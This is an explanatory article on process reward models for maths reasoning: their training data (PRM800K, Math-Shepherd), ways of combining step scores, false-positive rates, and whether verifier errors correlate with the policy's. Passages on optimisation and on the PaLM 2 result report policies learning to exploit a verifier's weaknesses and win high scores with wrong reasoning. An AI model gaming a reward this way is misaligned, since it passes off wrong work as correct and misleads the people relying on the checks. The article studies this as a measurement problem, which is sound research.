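# Process reward models: how they are trained and whether their errors follow the policy's

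## What a process reward model does, and what correlated errors are

A process reward model (PRM) is a machine-learning model that scores each step of a written chain of reasoning, usually one produced by a large language model solving a mathematics problem. Developers use the scores to choose among finished solutions, to guide the writing of new ones, or to train the model that writes them. That model is called the policy (also the generator or solver). A rollout is a solution sampled from the policy, or a sampled continuation of a partial solution.

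Policies and PRMs are both made by further training a pretrained language model, called the backbone. When they share a backbone, as they often do, the PRM may have the same gaps as the policy and accept the wrong steps the policy tends to write, which would make it least reliable on the errors it most needs to catch.

The outcome reward model (ORM), which predates the PRM, gives one score to a whole solution and is trained on whether the final answer was right. "Verifier" is a broader term that covers PRMs, ORMs, language models prompted to judge an answer, and programs such as unit tests for code.

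### One solution, scored step by step

*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023) shows an algebra problem from the interface OpenAI's human labellers used. The task is to find the numerator of a fraction that equals 2/5 and whose denominator is 7 less than 3 times the numerator. The answer is 14. Suppose a policy calls the numerator x and wrongly expands 2(3x − 7) as 6x − 7. The table gives invented scores from two PRMs.

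| Step | PRM that catches the slip | PRM that misses it |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Let x be the numerator, so the denominator is 3x − 7 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| 2. x/(3x − 7) = 2/5 | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 3. 5x = 2(3x − 7) | 0.97 | 0.97 |
| 4. 5x = 6x − 7 (wrong) | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| 5. x = 7 | 0.20 | 0.95 |
| Product of the scores | 0.03 | 0.83 |
| Minimum | 0.15 | 0.93 |
| Last step | 0.20 | 0.95 |

At each step the PRM takes in the problem and everything written so far, and puts out a number between 0 and 1. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write this as

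r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t))

where x is the problem, s_1 to s_t are the steps so far, f is the network's raw output and σ is a function that squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Training pushes r_t towards a step label y, which is 1 for a correct step and 0 for a wrong one. The usual penalty is −y·log r_t − (1 − y)·log(1 − r_t). On step 4 it comes to 0.16 for the PRM that catches the slip and 2.66 for the one that misses it, so a confident mistake costs a great deal. A generative PRM writes out a critique of the step before it gives the score.

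Step 5 follows from step 4 but relies on a wrong equation, so it is not obvious how to label it. Lightman and colleagues avoid the question by labelling steps only up to the first mistake.

To compare whole solutions, a system has to combine the step scores into one number. It can use their product, which is the probability that every step is right if the scores are taken at face value, or their minimum, which is the score of the weakest step. Lightman and colleagues found little difference between the two. Choosing among 1,860 solutions per problem, their PRM picked a right one for 78.2% of problems with the product and 77.6% with the minimum. However, the product penalises longer solutions. Ten steps at 0.97 give a product of 0.74, while five steps at 0.95 give 0.77, so the longer solution ranks lower even though each of its steps scored higher.

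The simplest use of a PRM is best-of-N, in which a system samples N solutions and keeps the one with the highest score. If a correct solution to the algebra problem scored 0.80 by the product, best-of-N with the PRM in the right-hand column would return x = 7.

Step-level search uses the scores earlier, before the solutions are complete. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) tests PRMs in a beam search, which keeps four partial solutions, samples several next steps for each and continues from the four with the highest scores.

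The scores can also serve as a training reward. A reinforcement-learning algorithm then adjusts the policy to make high-scoring steps more likely, and the policy gets feedback at every step instead of only at the end.

### Two meanings of a step score

A score of 0.3 on step 4 could estimate the probability that the step is valid algebra, or the probability that this policy, continuing from step 4, ends at 14. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, a report from Alibaba's Qwen team, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) use "PRM" only for models that judge validity and call models that predict success "value models". In practice, many models called PRMs predict success, because they learn from rollout labels, which record how often continuations sampled from a step reach the right final answer.

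Whether a step is valid doesn't determine how likely the policy is to reach the correct answer from it. Step 4 is invalid, but a policy that checks its work may put x = 7 back into the fraction, get 7/14 and start again. If it recovers three times in ten, the value of step 4 is 0.3. Step 3 is valid, but if the policy gets the bracket wrong four times in ten, and recovers from three in ten of those errors, the value of step 3 is only 0.72. With the same algebra, the value would be 1 for a policy that never got the bracket wrong, because a step's value always depends on the policy that continues from it.

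How the step scores should be combined also depends on what they mean. Probabilities that separate steps are valid can reasonably be multiplied, but a value already estimates whether the whole solution will end correctly, so multiplying values counts the same risk repeatedly. Zhang and colleagues found that the last step's score worked best for PRMs trained on rollout labels, and the product or minimum worked best for PRMs trained on human labels or another model's judgements. Feng, Kong and colleagues (2024), in *Step-by-Step Reasoning for Math Problems via Twisted Sequential Monte Carlo*, found much the same pattern with two other policies. They also report that validity scores were a poor guide for search, since the policy may be unlikely to finish a valid partial solution.

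Papers do not consistently follow this advice. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) uses the product of the step scores for PRMs that classify steps as right or wrong, including one trained on rollout labels, and the minimum for PRMs with real-valued scores. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* uses the last step's score. Two published best-of-N figures for the same PRM can therefore differ solely because the step scores were combined differently.

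### What false positives cost

The true positive rate (TPR) is the share of correct solutions that a verifier accepts, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. A PRM accepts a solution when it gives the solution a score above some threshold. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, define both rates for a pair of one solver (here, the policy) and one verifier. The FPR is measured on the wrong solutions that the policy writes, so the same PRM can have an FPR of 10% on one policy and 40% on another.

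Let p be the policy's accuracy on a problem. Of many sampled solutions, a fraction p·TPR is right and accepted, and a fraction (1 − p)·FPR is wrong and accepted. The share of accepted solutions that are right is the precision:

precision = p·TPR / (p·TPR + (1 − p)·FPR)

More sampling does not raise it. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, made this point about programs and unit tests: a system that resamples until something passes is stuck with the false positives, whatever its budget. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, gives the exact curve. If s is the chance that the verifier accepts a single sample, the chance of submitting a right answer after N samples is the precision times 1 − (1 − s)^N, which climbs to the precision and stops there. (Lu and colleagues subtract the policy's own accuracy from the precision and call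 the difference verifier gain.)

As N grows, the accuracy of best-of-N approaches the share of right answers among those with the very highest scores, which can be higher or lower than the share among all accepted answers. Iyengar found that taking the top-scored answer from one combined scorer gave 86 to 93% accuracy on MATH-500, a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with about 81% for acceptance by language-model judges. On the science questions of GPQA, the same method gave about 43%, compared with 46 to 49% for a single call to one judge.

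Average rates hide differences between problems. Suppose the policy is right 90% of the time on half the problems and 10% of the time on the other half. The verifier's true positive rate is 90% on every problem, and its false positive rate averages 20% across problems. The system samples answers to each problem until the verifier accepts one.

| Where the false positives fall | FPR on easy / hard problems | Precision on easy / hard problems | Accepted answers that are right |
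|---|---|---|---|
| Evenly | 20% / 20% | 98% / 33% | 65% |
| All on hard problems | 0% / 40% | 100% / 20% | 60% |
| All on easy problems | 40% / 0% | 95% / 100% | 98% |

Putting the averages into the formula (p = 50%, TPR = 90%, FPR = 20%) gives 82%, which is wrong in all three cases. Much of the gap between the rows arises because easy problems have few wrong answers. When the FPR is averaged over wrong answers instead of problems, it is 20% in the first row, 36% in the second and 4% in the third, so it matters which average a paper reports. Reaching 98% also takes many samples on hard problems. The verifier accepts only 9% of them, so the system needs about eleven per problem.

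It is unclear which row is most realistic. *Variation in Verification* (2025) found that difficulty mainly lowers a verifier's TPR and has no consistent effect on how well it rejects wrong answers, which is closest to the first row. Iyengar found that a model checking software patches was more lenient on easy issues, which is closer to the third. So we cannot assume that false positives are concentrated on hard problems.

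They can also cluster in another way. A policy that fails a problem nine times in ten may make the same mistake nearly every time it fails. The FPR on that problem is then close to 0 if the PRM detects the mistake and close to 1 if it doesn't.

### Why a verifier accepts a particular mistake

Lightman and colleagues give an example of a wrong step that their PRM failed to catch. Alice and Bob each have a bag with one ball in each of five colours. Alice moves a random ball to Bob's bag, then Bob moves a random ball back. The task is to find the probability that the two bags end up with the same contents. The policy counted 5 favourable outcomes out of 30, but there are 10, because Bob's bag holds two balls of the colour Alice moved and he can return either. The policy solved this problem 18.5% of the time.

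Several explanations fit. The count may be easy for both the policy and the PRM to get wrong (shared difficulty). The PRM may pass most steps that look plausible, whoever wrote them (general leniency). Or the PRM may be especially prone to accept mistakes that GPT-4 makes, since both it and the policy were built from GPT-4. The policy cannot have learned in training to write steps this PRM wrongly passes, because Lightman and colleagues never trained the policy against it.

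Errors are correlated, in the strict sense, when the verifier wrongly accepts this policy's mistakes more often than leniency and difficulty alone would predict. This happens when the verifier tends to accept mistakes it would make itself, or when the policy has learned to exploit the verifier. Distinguishing these causes requires comparisons across policies, verifiers and problems, because a single accepted step could result from any of them.

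The simplest comparison is the FPR by generator, meaning one verifier's FPR on the wrong answers of several policies. A higher FPR for one policy doesn't by itself show that the verifier's errors are correlated with that policy's. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, Iyengar found that the basic unit tests passed 1.5% of the wrong programs from Vicuna-7B, a weak model, and 31% of those from GPT-4o. Unit tests share no backbone with either model, so the gap presumably arose because GPT-4o's wrong programs were closer to correct.

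Comparing policies at a fixed threshold can also mislead. For 16 of 19 reward models, wrong mathematics answers from a 70-billion-parameter Llama model passed a fixed threshold more often than those from the 8-billion-parameter version. When Iyengar reset the threshold for each policy so that 90% of its right answers passed, the count fell to 9 of 19, about what chance would produce. The reward models had been giving the larger model's answers higher scores whether they were right or wrong.

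Stroebl and colleagues count false positives as the share of passing programs that are wrong. Their finding that weaker models have more false positives and Iyengar's result can therefore both hold, though they sound like opposites. For example, with a perfect TPR, wrong programs make up 31% of those that pass for a model with 10% accuracy and a 5% FPR, but 3% for a model with 90% accuracy and a 30% FPR.

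An own-model odds ratio comes closer to measuring correlated errors in the strict sense. *Verification Mirage* (Jin, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) had six vision-language models answer medical questions about images, then had each model judge the wrong answers of all six without being told which model had written them, for a total of 122,364 verdicts. The paper's regression adjusts for each verifier's leniency, for how readily each generator's errors are accepted in general, and for differences between questions. The odds ratio then measures how much higher the odds of acceptance are when verifier and generator are the same model. It ranged from 2.32 to 8.53 across the six models. A verifier that accepts half of other models' wrong answers to a question would accept about 70% of its own at the low end of that range and about 90% at the high end.

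Some of this is simply self-preference, since the models also favoured their own right answers in a second test with equal numbers of right and wrong answers. On average, the preference was about 7 percentage points stronger for wrong answers, but this difference varied widely between models. On the odds-ratio scale, it wasn't statistically significant for any single model after correction for multiple tests. The test also used prompted models and images, so although its design would work for PRMs, the size of the effect may differ.

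### Agreement between repeated checks

A developer who distrusts one verdict may ask for more, but whether that helps depends on how much the verdicts repeat one another. The usual measure for repeated verdicts on the same answers is the intraclass correlation, which is the share of the total variation in verdicts that comes from differences between answers rather than differences between repeated verdicts on the same answer. At 1, a second verdict always repeats the first. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) reports values from 0.50 to 0.93 when a model judges the same item ten times on VerifyBench, a benchmark for answer-checking.

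A correlation ρ converts into a number of effective votes. For n verdicts it is

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

which equals n when ρ is 0 and can never exceed 1/ρ, however many verdicts one buys. The ten verdicts on VerifyBench were worth between 1.07 and 1.81. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families on questions about whether one sentence follows from another. He correlated their errors and not their raw verdicts, which is the right choice here, since two perfect judges would also agree all the time. The average correlation was 0.39, and the nine judges were worth about 2.2 votes. *SynthAVE* (2026), with 21 judges of shopping data, split the figure by family: 0.53 for pairs of judges from the same family and 0.34 for pairs from different ones. So a common origin adds to the correlation, but most of it is there without one.

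Shared difficulty could explain that remainder. Kohli tested this by shuffling each judge's errors among items of similar difficulty, and the average correlation dropped to 0.06, so difficulty as he measured it seems to explain only a small part of the 0.39. He measured difficulty by how much human annotators disagreed, but a question can be hard for language models without dividing people, so difficulty probably explains more than his figures suggest.

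Effective votes are also only a rough guide to what a majority vote will do. *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* (2026) points out that the formula describes averaging standardised errors. Iyengar derives a condition for votes directly. Voting lowers the precision ceiling when it multiplies false acceptances by a larger factor than true ones. A third of the wrong MATH-500 answers he studied got past at least six of eight judges. Going from one judge call to a majority of nine raised the acceptance of wrong answers from 50.7% to 53.4%, and of right answers from 93.1% to 95.5%. The condition therefore held in the pooled figures, though the average precision per problem hardly moved. On GPQA, nine calls cut the acceptance of wrong answers by a quarter, and voting helped.

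### Three routes to a shared error

A PRM can come to share its policy's errors through its labels, through its backbone or through optimisation.

A PRM learns from its labels, including their mistakes. Rollout labels depend on the completer, the model that samples the continuations. In Math-Shepherd and much of the later work, the completer is the policy itself or a closely related model. A wrong step gets a good label if the completer still reaches the right answer from it, and a sound step gets a bad label if the completer can't. Zhang and colleagues attribute the noise in their own rollout labels to this dependence on the policy model.

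Sharing a backbone between the policy and the PRM is close to standard practice. Lightman and colleagues fine-tuned all their large models, both policy and reward models, from GPT-4. For each policy, Feng and colleagues trained the reward models from the same pretrained model. Zhang and colleagues started their smaller PRM from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and ran their main best-of-8 test on solutions by Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. A gap in what the backbone learned could lead the policy to write a wrong step and the PRM to score that step highly. This is a reason to expect shared errors, but it doesn't show how often they occur, and training on good labels may close some of the gap.

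Optimisation can correlate a PRM's errors with the policy's even when the two models have no common origin. Any search for high scores will also find wrong answers that happen to score high, and a harder search finds more of them. On the easiest problems, Lightman and colleagues found that their ORM's accuracy fell slightly as the number of samples grew, while their PRM's held steady. Training, unlike sampling, also changes the policy, and Stroebl and colleagues warn that models trained on feedback from imperfect verifiers may learn to exploit the verifiers' weaknesses instead of solving the task. A PRM with its own backbone and careful human labels can still be exploited this way, because training pushes the policy towards whichever wrong steps that PRM accepts.

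## PRM800K: human labels on one model's solutions

Human step labels don't depend on which problems a model can solve, so a PRM is less likely to pick up the policy's errors from its training data. It may still share those errors if it and the policy are built from the same pretrained model, as they were in two early PRM studies that relied on human labels.

### Grade-school problems

In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues at DeepMind (2022) compared feedback on final answers with feedback on reasoning. They used a 70-billion-parameter language model and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured final-answer error, the share of problems the system gets wrong, and trace error, the share of right answers whose reasoning contains at least one wrong step. Human annotators judged the reasoning on 200 problems per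 system.

One problem describes a boat that takes on two litres of water for every ten feet rowed. A policy trained only on final answers wrote that the boat took on 2/10 = 0.2 litres for every ten feet, when it should have written every foot. It then gave the total for 80 feet as 1.6 litres, but put 16 as its final answer. Because 16 is correct, checking only the final answer would miss these errors.

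Some policies learned from GSM8K's written solutions, and others only from whether their final answers were right. Each system sampled 96 solutions per problem, then chose an answer by majority vote or by a vote weighted by a reward model's scores.

| What the policy learned from | Who chose the answer | Final-answer error | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
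| Written solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Final answers | ORM | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Written solutions | ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Written solutions | PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% |
| Written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the ORM | ORM | 12.7% | 3.4% |
| Written solutions, then reinforcement learning against the PRM | PRM | 12.9% | 3.8% |

Feedback on reasoning had little effect on final-answer error but a large effect on trace error. The paper's headline result is a fall in trace error from 14.0% to 3.4%, but the 14.0% comes from an earlier system built on a different model, Google's PaLM-540B, and the 3.4% from a policy trained against an ORM. The trace errors are also noisy. The 3.4% would be 0% if both annotators had to object to a solution, and 6.8% if only one did. So the figures can't be used to distinguish the ORM from the PRM.

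The ORM did so well because it had learned to check steps, although it was trained only on final-answer labels. Its predictions agreed with the human step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels only 77% of the time. Uesato and colleagues suspect that recognising a correct step is easier for the model than working out the answer. They warn that this may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps seldom lead to right answers.

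To make the PRM's training data, annotators compared the policy's solution with a reference solution and marked the first major mistake. They labelled 1,560 of the policy's solutions to 530 problems, and the policy's majority vote was wrong on every one of those problems. The PRM was also more closely related to the policy than a shared backbone implies, because its training started from the ORM's weights, and the ORM's training had started from the policy's. Still, using the PRM to weight the votes cut final-answer error from 22.3% to 14.1%, which a PRM that accepted whatever the policy usually wrote could not have done.

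The gain did not carry over to harder problems. On pre-algebra questions from MATH, a set of competition problems, the same policy got 67.7% of final answers wrong with the PRM and 67.6% wrong with a plain majority vote.

In a preliminary experiment, Uesato and colleagues had the PRM choose each next step from 96 candidates instead of choosing among finished solutions, and the results got slightly worse. One of them read through the failures and found that all 96 candidates often contained exactly the same mistake. No PRM could have picked a correct step from those candidates, whatever its backbone, so such failures shouldn't count as shared errors.

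### How OpenAI collected its labels

Lightman and colleagues moved to the harder MATH problems and collected about eighty times as many step labels. They first trained the base GPT-4 model on 1.5 billion tokens of mathematical text. To make the policy, they sampled solutions to MATH problems, kept those with the right final answer, and fine-tuned the model on them to write one step per line. The PRM started from the same mathematically trained model, so it and the policy shared both GPT-4's original pretraining and the additional mathematical training.

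Human labellers then rated each of the policy's steps as positive, neutral or negative. A positive step is correct, reasonable and moves towards the solution, while a neutral step is correct and reasonable but makes no progress. All other steps are negative, though labellers could also mark doubtful cases as neutral, such as a step that is valid but subtly misleading. They saw the correct final answer but no worked solution, so that they wouldn't favour one method over another.

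For nearly all of the data, labellers stopped at the first negative step, so step 5 of the earlier algebra example would get no label. (Under the scheme of Uesato and colleagues, it would count as incorrect.) Stopping early saves labour and makes the comparison with an ORM fairer, because both reward models learn that a wrong solution contains a mistake, and the PRM's only extra information is where the first one is.

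Labellers had to pass a screening test, agreeing with the researchers on at least 75% of 30 solutions, and the researchers kept checking their work afterwards. The project produced 1,085,590 step labels on 101,599 solutions. Removing quality-control items and unfinished tasks left about 800,000 labels, on 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. OpenAI published the dataset as PRM800K, and all its solutions came from the same policy.

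Lightman and colleagues trained the PRM by ordinary next-token prediction. After the last token of each step, the model predicts a token that stands for positive, negative or neutral, and training raises the probability of the label that the human gave. The trained PRM can score every step of a solution in a single pass. They counted neutral steps as correct when scoring, but counting them as incorrect lowered the final result only from 78.2% to 77.4%.

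### Results on MATH and on recent exams

The 78.2% is the PRM's best-of-1,860 result on 500 held-out MATH problems. On the same samples, Lightman and colleagues report 72.4% for the ORM and 69.6% for majority voting. The PRM was ahead at every N, and its lead grew with N. A larger sample also contains more wrong solutions that the PRM might score too highly, so its growing lead is fairly good evidence that such solutions were too rare to cancel the benefit of sampling more.

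The PRM still chose a wrong answer for 109 of the 500 problems. For each, either no sampled solution was right, or the PRM scored a wrong one above every right one. Only the second kind of failure is an error by the PRM, and the 78.2% figure doesn't separate the two. OpenAI released the scored samples, so anyone could count each kind.

Some individual problems are informative, although Lightman and colleagues chose them by hand. One is to simplify tan 100° + 4 sin 100°. The policy solves it 0.1% of the time, so about two of its 1,860 attempts should be correct. The PRM ranked a correct one first, so it must have ranked well over a thousand wrong solutions below it, even though the policy and the PRM share the same backbone. On another problem, the policy factored x⁴ + 4 as if it were a difference of squares, and the PRM caught the mistake.

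The PRM missed some mistakes that look no harder. In one solution, the policy subtracted 12x from the left side of an equation but not from the right, and got x = 2 instead of x = 5. In another, it left the leading zeros out of the repeating part of a decimal. These mistakes are easy to make and overlook, so they could reflect a gap in GPT-4, but a careless human reader might miss them too.

Lightman and colleagues also tested each method on 234 questions from Advanced Placement (AP) exams and from the AMC 10 and 12, two American high-school mathematics competitions. The exams were too recent to have been in GPT-4's pretraining data. Each method chose among 100 solutions per question.

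| Exam | Questions | PRM | ORM | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AP Calculus | 45 | 86.7% | 68.9% | 80.0% |
| AP Chemistry | 60 | 80.0% | 68.9% | 71.7% |
| AP Physics | 45 | 86.7% | 77.8% | 82.2% |
| AMC 10 and 12 | 84 | 53.2% | 49.1% | 32.8% |
| All | 234 | 72.9% | 63.8% | 61.3% |

The PRM came first on every exam, which suggests that it hadn't merely learned the training problems. It got about 27 more questions right than majority voting, but 17 of those were in the AMC, the exams most like MATH. The ORM did worse than majority voting on all three AP exams. Because the policy stayed the same, the test shows how well the PRM works on new problems but not on another model's mistakes. OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023), which announced the work, left open whether the results would hold outside mathematics.

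These are historical results. The 500 problems became the MATH-500 benchmark, on which the best models listed in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026) score between 98.2% and 99.2%. A policy scoring in that range gets only four to nine problems wrong, too few to measure a PRM's false positive rate.

### A controlled comparison with smaller models

The gap between 78.2% and 72.4% can't all be credited to step labels, because the two reward models were trained on different solutions. The ORM's training set was more than ten times larger and was an ordinary sample of the policy's solutions, while the PRM's consisted mostly of wrong solutions that OpenAI had picked because they were hard to recognize as wrong.

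A fair comparison needed several kinds of label on the same solutions, and human labels were too expensive. Lightman and colleagues therefore used the large PRM as the labeller. They took smaller models, pretrained with roughly 200 times less computation than GPT-4, and sampled between 1 and 200 solutions per problem from a small policy. They then trained three series of small reward models on these solutions:

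- a PRM with step labels from the large PRM, up to the first step it rejected
- an ORM with one label per solution, positive only if the large PRM accepted every step
- an ORM with one label per solution, based on the final answer.

Lightman and colleagues counted a step as rejected if the large PRM assigned more than a 20% probability to its being negative. They set the threshold this low because they had noticed that the PRM was slightly biased towards positive labels, a mild case of the general leniency described in the previous section.

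The small PRM outperformed both ORMs at every training set size, measured by best-of-500. *Let's Verify Step by Step* attributes this to the extra information in step labels. Most solutions to a hard problem contain an error somewhere, so a wrong final answer gives the model little information, while a step label shows it where the reasoning first failed. The ORM trained on the large PRM's labels did noticeably better than the one trained on final answers, since the large PRM can reject a right answer reached by bad reasoning.

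This also helps explain why Uesato and colleagues found so little difference between their two reward models. In the small-scale results, a little step supervision performed about as well as a lot of outcome supervision. Uesato and colleagues used 1,560 human-labelled solutions for the PRM and 96 samples per training problem for the ORM.

The large PRM's mistakes must have passed into the small PRM's labels. Whenever the large PRM accepted a wrong step, the small PRM learned to accept it too. Labels based on final answers don't have this flaw, and the final test checked answers against the correct ones, so the step labels did better despite the flaw.

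### Labelling the mistakes that fool the PRM

For about 95% of PRM800K, Lightman and colleagues showed labellers "convincing wrong-answer solutions", meaning solutions with a wrong final answer that the current PRM scored highly. Many other wrong solutions contain an obvious mistake that the PRM already catches, so labelling them teaches it little. In each of ten rounds, they sampled new solutions from the policy, ranked them with the latest PRM, sent the highest-scoring wrong ones to the labellers, and retrained the PRM on all the data collected so far. Choosing training examples based on what the model still gets wrong is a form of active learning.

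Lightman and colleagues used the method to get more out of each label, but it is also an early remedy for errors that the policy and the PRM share. When the policy has written a mistake and the PRM has passed it, a human label adds information that both models lacked. This works without anyone first knowing whether the PRM's error came from the backbone, from leniency or from the difficulty of the problem.

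However, the method needs problems with known answers, and it mostly overlooks wrong steps that happen to lead to a right answer. The boat solution above reached the right answer, so it would never have been selected as a wrong one. Only 13.2% of the solutions labelled in these ten rounds ended correctly.

To estimate the benefit of active learning, Lightman and colleagues returned to the small models. They trained a small PRM on one solution per problem and used it to score 1,000 more solutions per problem. They then built training sets from these, with 80% made up of the highest-scoring wrong solutions and 20% of the highest-scoring solutions among the rest. The large PRM again labelled the solutions. Comparing the trend lines with and without selection, they estimated that active learning made the data about 2.6 times as efficient. The largest set, with 200 solutions per problem, fell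 slightly below the trend. They attributed this to a lack of variety, since the set used a fifth of the pool.

The 2.6 figure might be higher or lower if people did the labelling. When a mistake is subtle enough that the small PRM scores it as correct, the large PRM may also label it correct, which would reinforce the small PRM's error. People would probably catch some of these mistakes, but they also find convincing mistakes harder to spot than obvious ones. The figure measures how efficiently the small PRM learned to pick right answers, not how many of the mistakes it shared with the policy were eliminated.

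Lightman and colleagues tried retraining the selecting PRM between rounds with the small models. This should have helped further, because each new version misses different mistakes, but the process became unstable for reasons they couldn't diagnose, and the resulting PRMs were no better. PRM800K was collected with ten rounds of retraining. They could not afford to collect a second human-labelled dataset without retraining, so whether it improved the large PRM is unknown.

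In *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning*, Duan, Liu and colleagues (2025) build on Lightman and colleagues' selective labelling. They select solutions the PRM is unsure about and have a stronger reasoning model label them. This halved the labelling needed for the same score on ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step in a solution. But it seems less effective than the original method against errors the PRM shares with the policy. In their main experiment, the PRM and the policy both start from Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct. If a gap in that model leads the PRM to accept a mistake confidently, the solution never reaches the labeller. Part of the test for uncertainty is whether several small output layers disagree, but these layers share one backbone and may well agree on the same mistake. Lightman and colleagues avoided this problem by using the known final answer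 to find mistakes the PRM had confidently accepted.

Juneja, Nathani and Wang (2025), in *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models*, go further and train a second model to produce the convincing mistakes. It rewrites correct steps from reference solutions and earns a reward of 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. An algorithm decides whether a step is wrong by comparing its numbers, nouns and order of operations with the reference, so no language model supplies the labels. The PRM learns from the mistakes of past versions of its opponent as well as the current one, to keep it from forgetting them. (Forgetting is an unlikely cause of the earlier instability, since Lightman and colleagues retrained on all the labels they had.)

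This raised accuracy by 3.4 percentage points over the strongest competing PRM, averaged over several benchmarks. The opponent and the PRM are both built on Llama-3.1-8B, but the tests used GPT-OSS and Gemma models as policies. The gain therefore shows that training against a related model's deliberate errors helps with unrelated policies. The tests don't show whether the PRM would still miss a Llama policy's natural mistakes.

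### One policy and one backbone

PRM800K can't show how much the GPT-4 policy and the GPT-4 PRM shared errors, because Lightman and colleagues trained no PRM from an unrelated backbone and never measured the PRM's false positive rate on another policy. They did use the large PRM to label a smaller policy's solutions in the controlled comparison, but they did not report whether it made more mistakes on one policy's solutions than on the other's.

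Testing the PRM on a second policy would not be enough to show whether sharing a backbone with the GPT-4 policy makes the PRM more likely to accept that policy's mistakes. The PRM was also trained on 75,000 of that policy's solutions, most of them chosen because an earlier PRM had wrongly rated them highly, and this training should make it less likely to accept such mistakes. A low false positive rate on the GPT-4 policy could therefore hide a weakness in the backbone, and a high rate on another policy might only reflect that the PRM wasn't trained on that policy's solutions.

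A second PRM, trained on the same labels but from an unrelated backbone of similar ability, would help to separate them. Both PRMs would then have trained on the same mistakes by the GPT-4 policy. If the GPT-4 PRM still accepted more of those mistakes, and the difference shrank or reversed on another policy's solutions, the likely reason would be the backbone it shares with the GPT-4 policy. This design would still put the second PRM at a slight disadvantage, because OpenAI chose most of the labeled solutions for their ability to fool a GPT-4 PRM.

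There is some evidence that it matters which policy's solutions a PRM is trained on. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally* (2024) reports that a PRM trained on PRM800K was easy to exploit, even by plain best-of-N, when the solutions came from Google's PaLM 2. It suggests this happened because the GPT-4 solutions in PRM800K were too different from PaLM 2's. Human labels for PaLM 2's solutions would have been expensive, so the experiments used labels computed from PaLM 2's rollouts, a method taken from Math-Shepherd.

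## Math-Shepherd: labels from the policy's own rollouts

Many mathematics problems come with a known final answer, which a program can easily check. In *Math-Shepherd*, Peiyi Wang, Lei Li and colleagues (2023) used such answers to label steps without human labellers. They defined the quality of a step as its potential to lead to the right answer, and estimated it by having a language model finish the solution several times. The labels therefore depend on which model finishes the solutions, so a PRM trained on them can pick up that model's weaknesses.

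### From final answers to step labels

To label a step, the method cuts the solution off just after it. The completer then samples N continuations from the problem and the steps so far, each ending in a final answer. A program compares these answers with the known answer. If K of the N answers are right, the soft label is K/N. The hard label is 1 if at least one answer is right and 0 if none is. For example, if two of eight answers are right, the soft label is 0.25 and the hard label is 1.

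Training uses the penalty from the first section, added up over the steps. With a soft label of 0.25, the penalty is smallest when the PRM's score is also 0.25, so the PRM learns to predict the completer's success rate. Hard labels lead to a different target. If one continuation succeeds with probability q, then, as *Training Data Efficiency in Multimodal Process Reward Models* (2026) sets out, the hard label is 1 with probability

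1 − (1 − q)^N

A PRM trained on hard labels with N = 8 therefore learns to predict the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds. If a single attempt from a given step succeeds 10% of the time, that chance is 57%.

Peiyi Wang and colleagues found little difference between PRMs trained on hard and soft labels. They used hard labels because these fit ordinary next-token training, with one marker token for "has potential" and another for "no potential". Zihan Wang, Yunxuan Li and colleagues (2024) independently developed the same method in *Multi-step Problem Solving Through a Verifier* and found that the better label depends on how the step scores are combined. With a Mistral-7B model on GSM8K, ranking solutions by their highest step score gave 80.3% accuracy with soft labels and 78.1% with hard labels. Ranking by the lowest step score gave 77.8% with soft labels and 79.2% with hard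 labels. They argue that low scores are less trustworthy than high ones because an imperfect completer often fails even when it starts from a good step.

### Reranking and reinforcement learning

For the training data, Peiyi Wang and colleagues sampled solutions to GSM8K and MATH problems from models with 7 and 13 billion parameters. They used LLemma-7B, an open mathematics model, as the completer, with N = 8. This produced about 170,000 labelled solutions for GSM8K and 270,000 for MATH. They built the GSM8K PRM on LLaMA2-70B and the MATH PRM on LLemma-34B.

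So the completer was a different model from the policy, though closely related to most of the policies tested. LLemma is derived from Llama 2, and the completer and the policies were all trained on MetaMATH, an expanded version of the GSM8K and MATH training sets. By contrast, Zihan Wang and colleagues used the same model to write the solutions and to complete them.

In the reranking test, each policy wrote 256 solutions per problem, and the PRM picked the one whose lowest step score was highest.

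| Policy | GSM8K: majority vote | GSM8K: ORM | GSM8K: PRM | MATH-500: majority vote | MATH-500: ORM | MATH-500: PRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA2-70B | 88.0% | 91.8% | 93.2% | 39.4% | 40.4% | 44.5% |
| LLemma-34B | 82.6% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 44.2% | 43.7% | 46.0% |
| DeepSeek-67B | 88.2% | 92.6% | 93.3% | 45.4% | 45.3% | 47.0% |

The PRM came first in all six comparisons, and its lead over the ORM was larger on the harder problems. On MATH it also beat a PRM trained on PRM800K. Peiyi Wang and colleagues suggest this is because PRM800K contains GPT-4's solutions, which differ from those of Llama models, and because their own dataset is four times as large. Since the datasets differ in both respects, the result doesn't show that rollout labels are as accurate as human ones.

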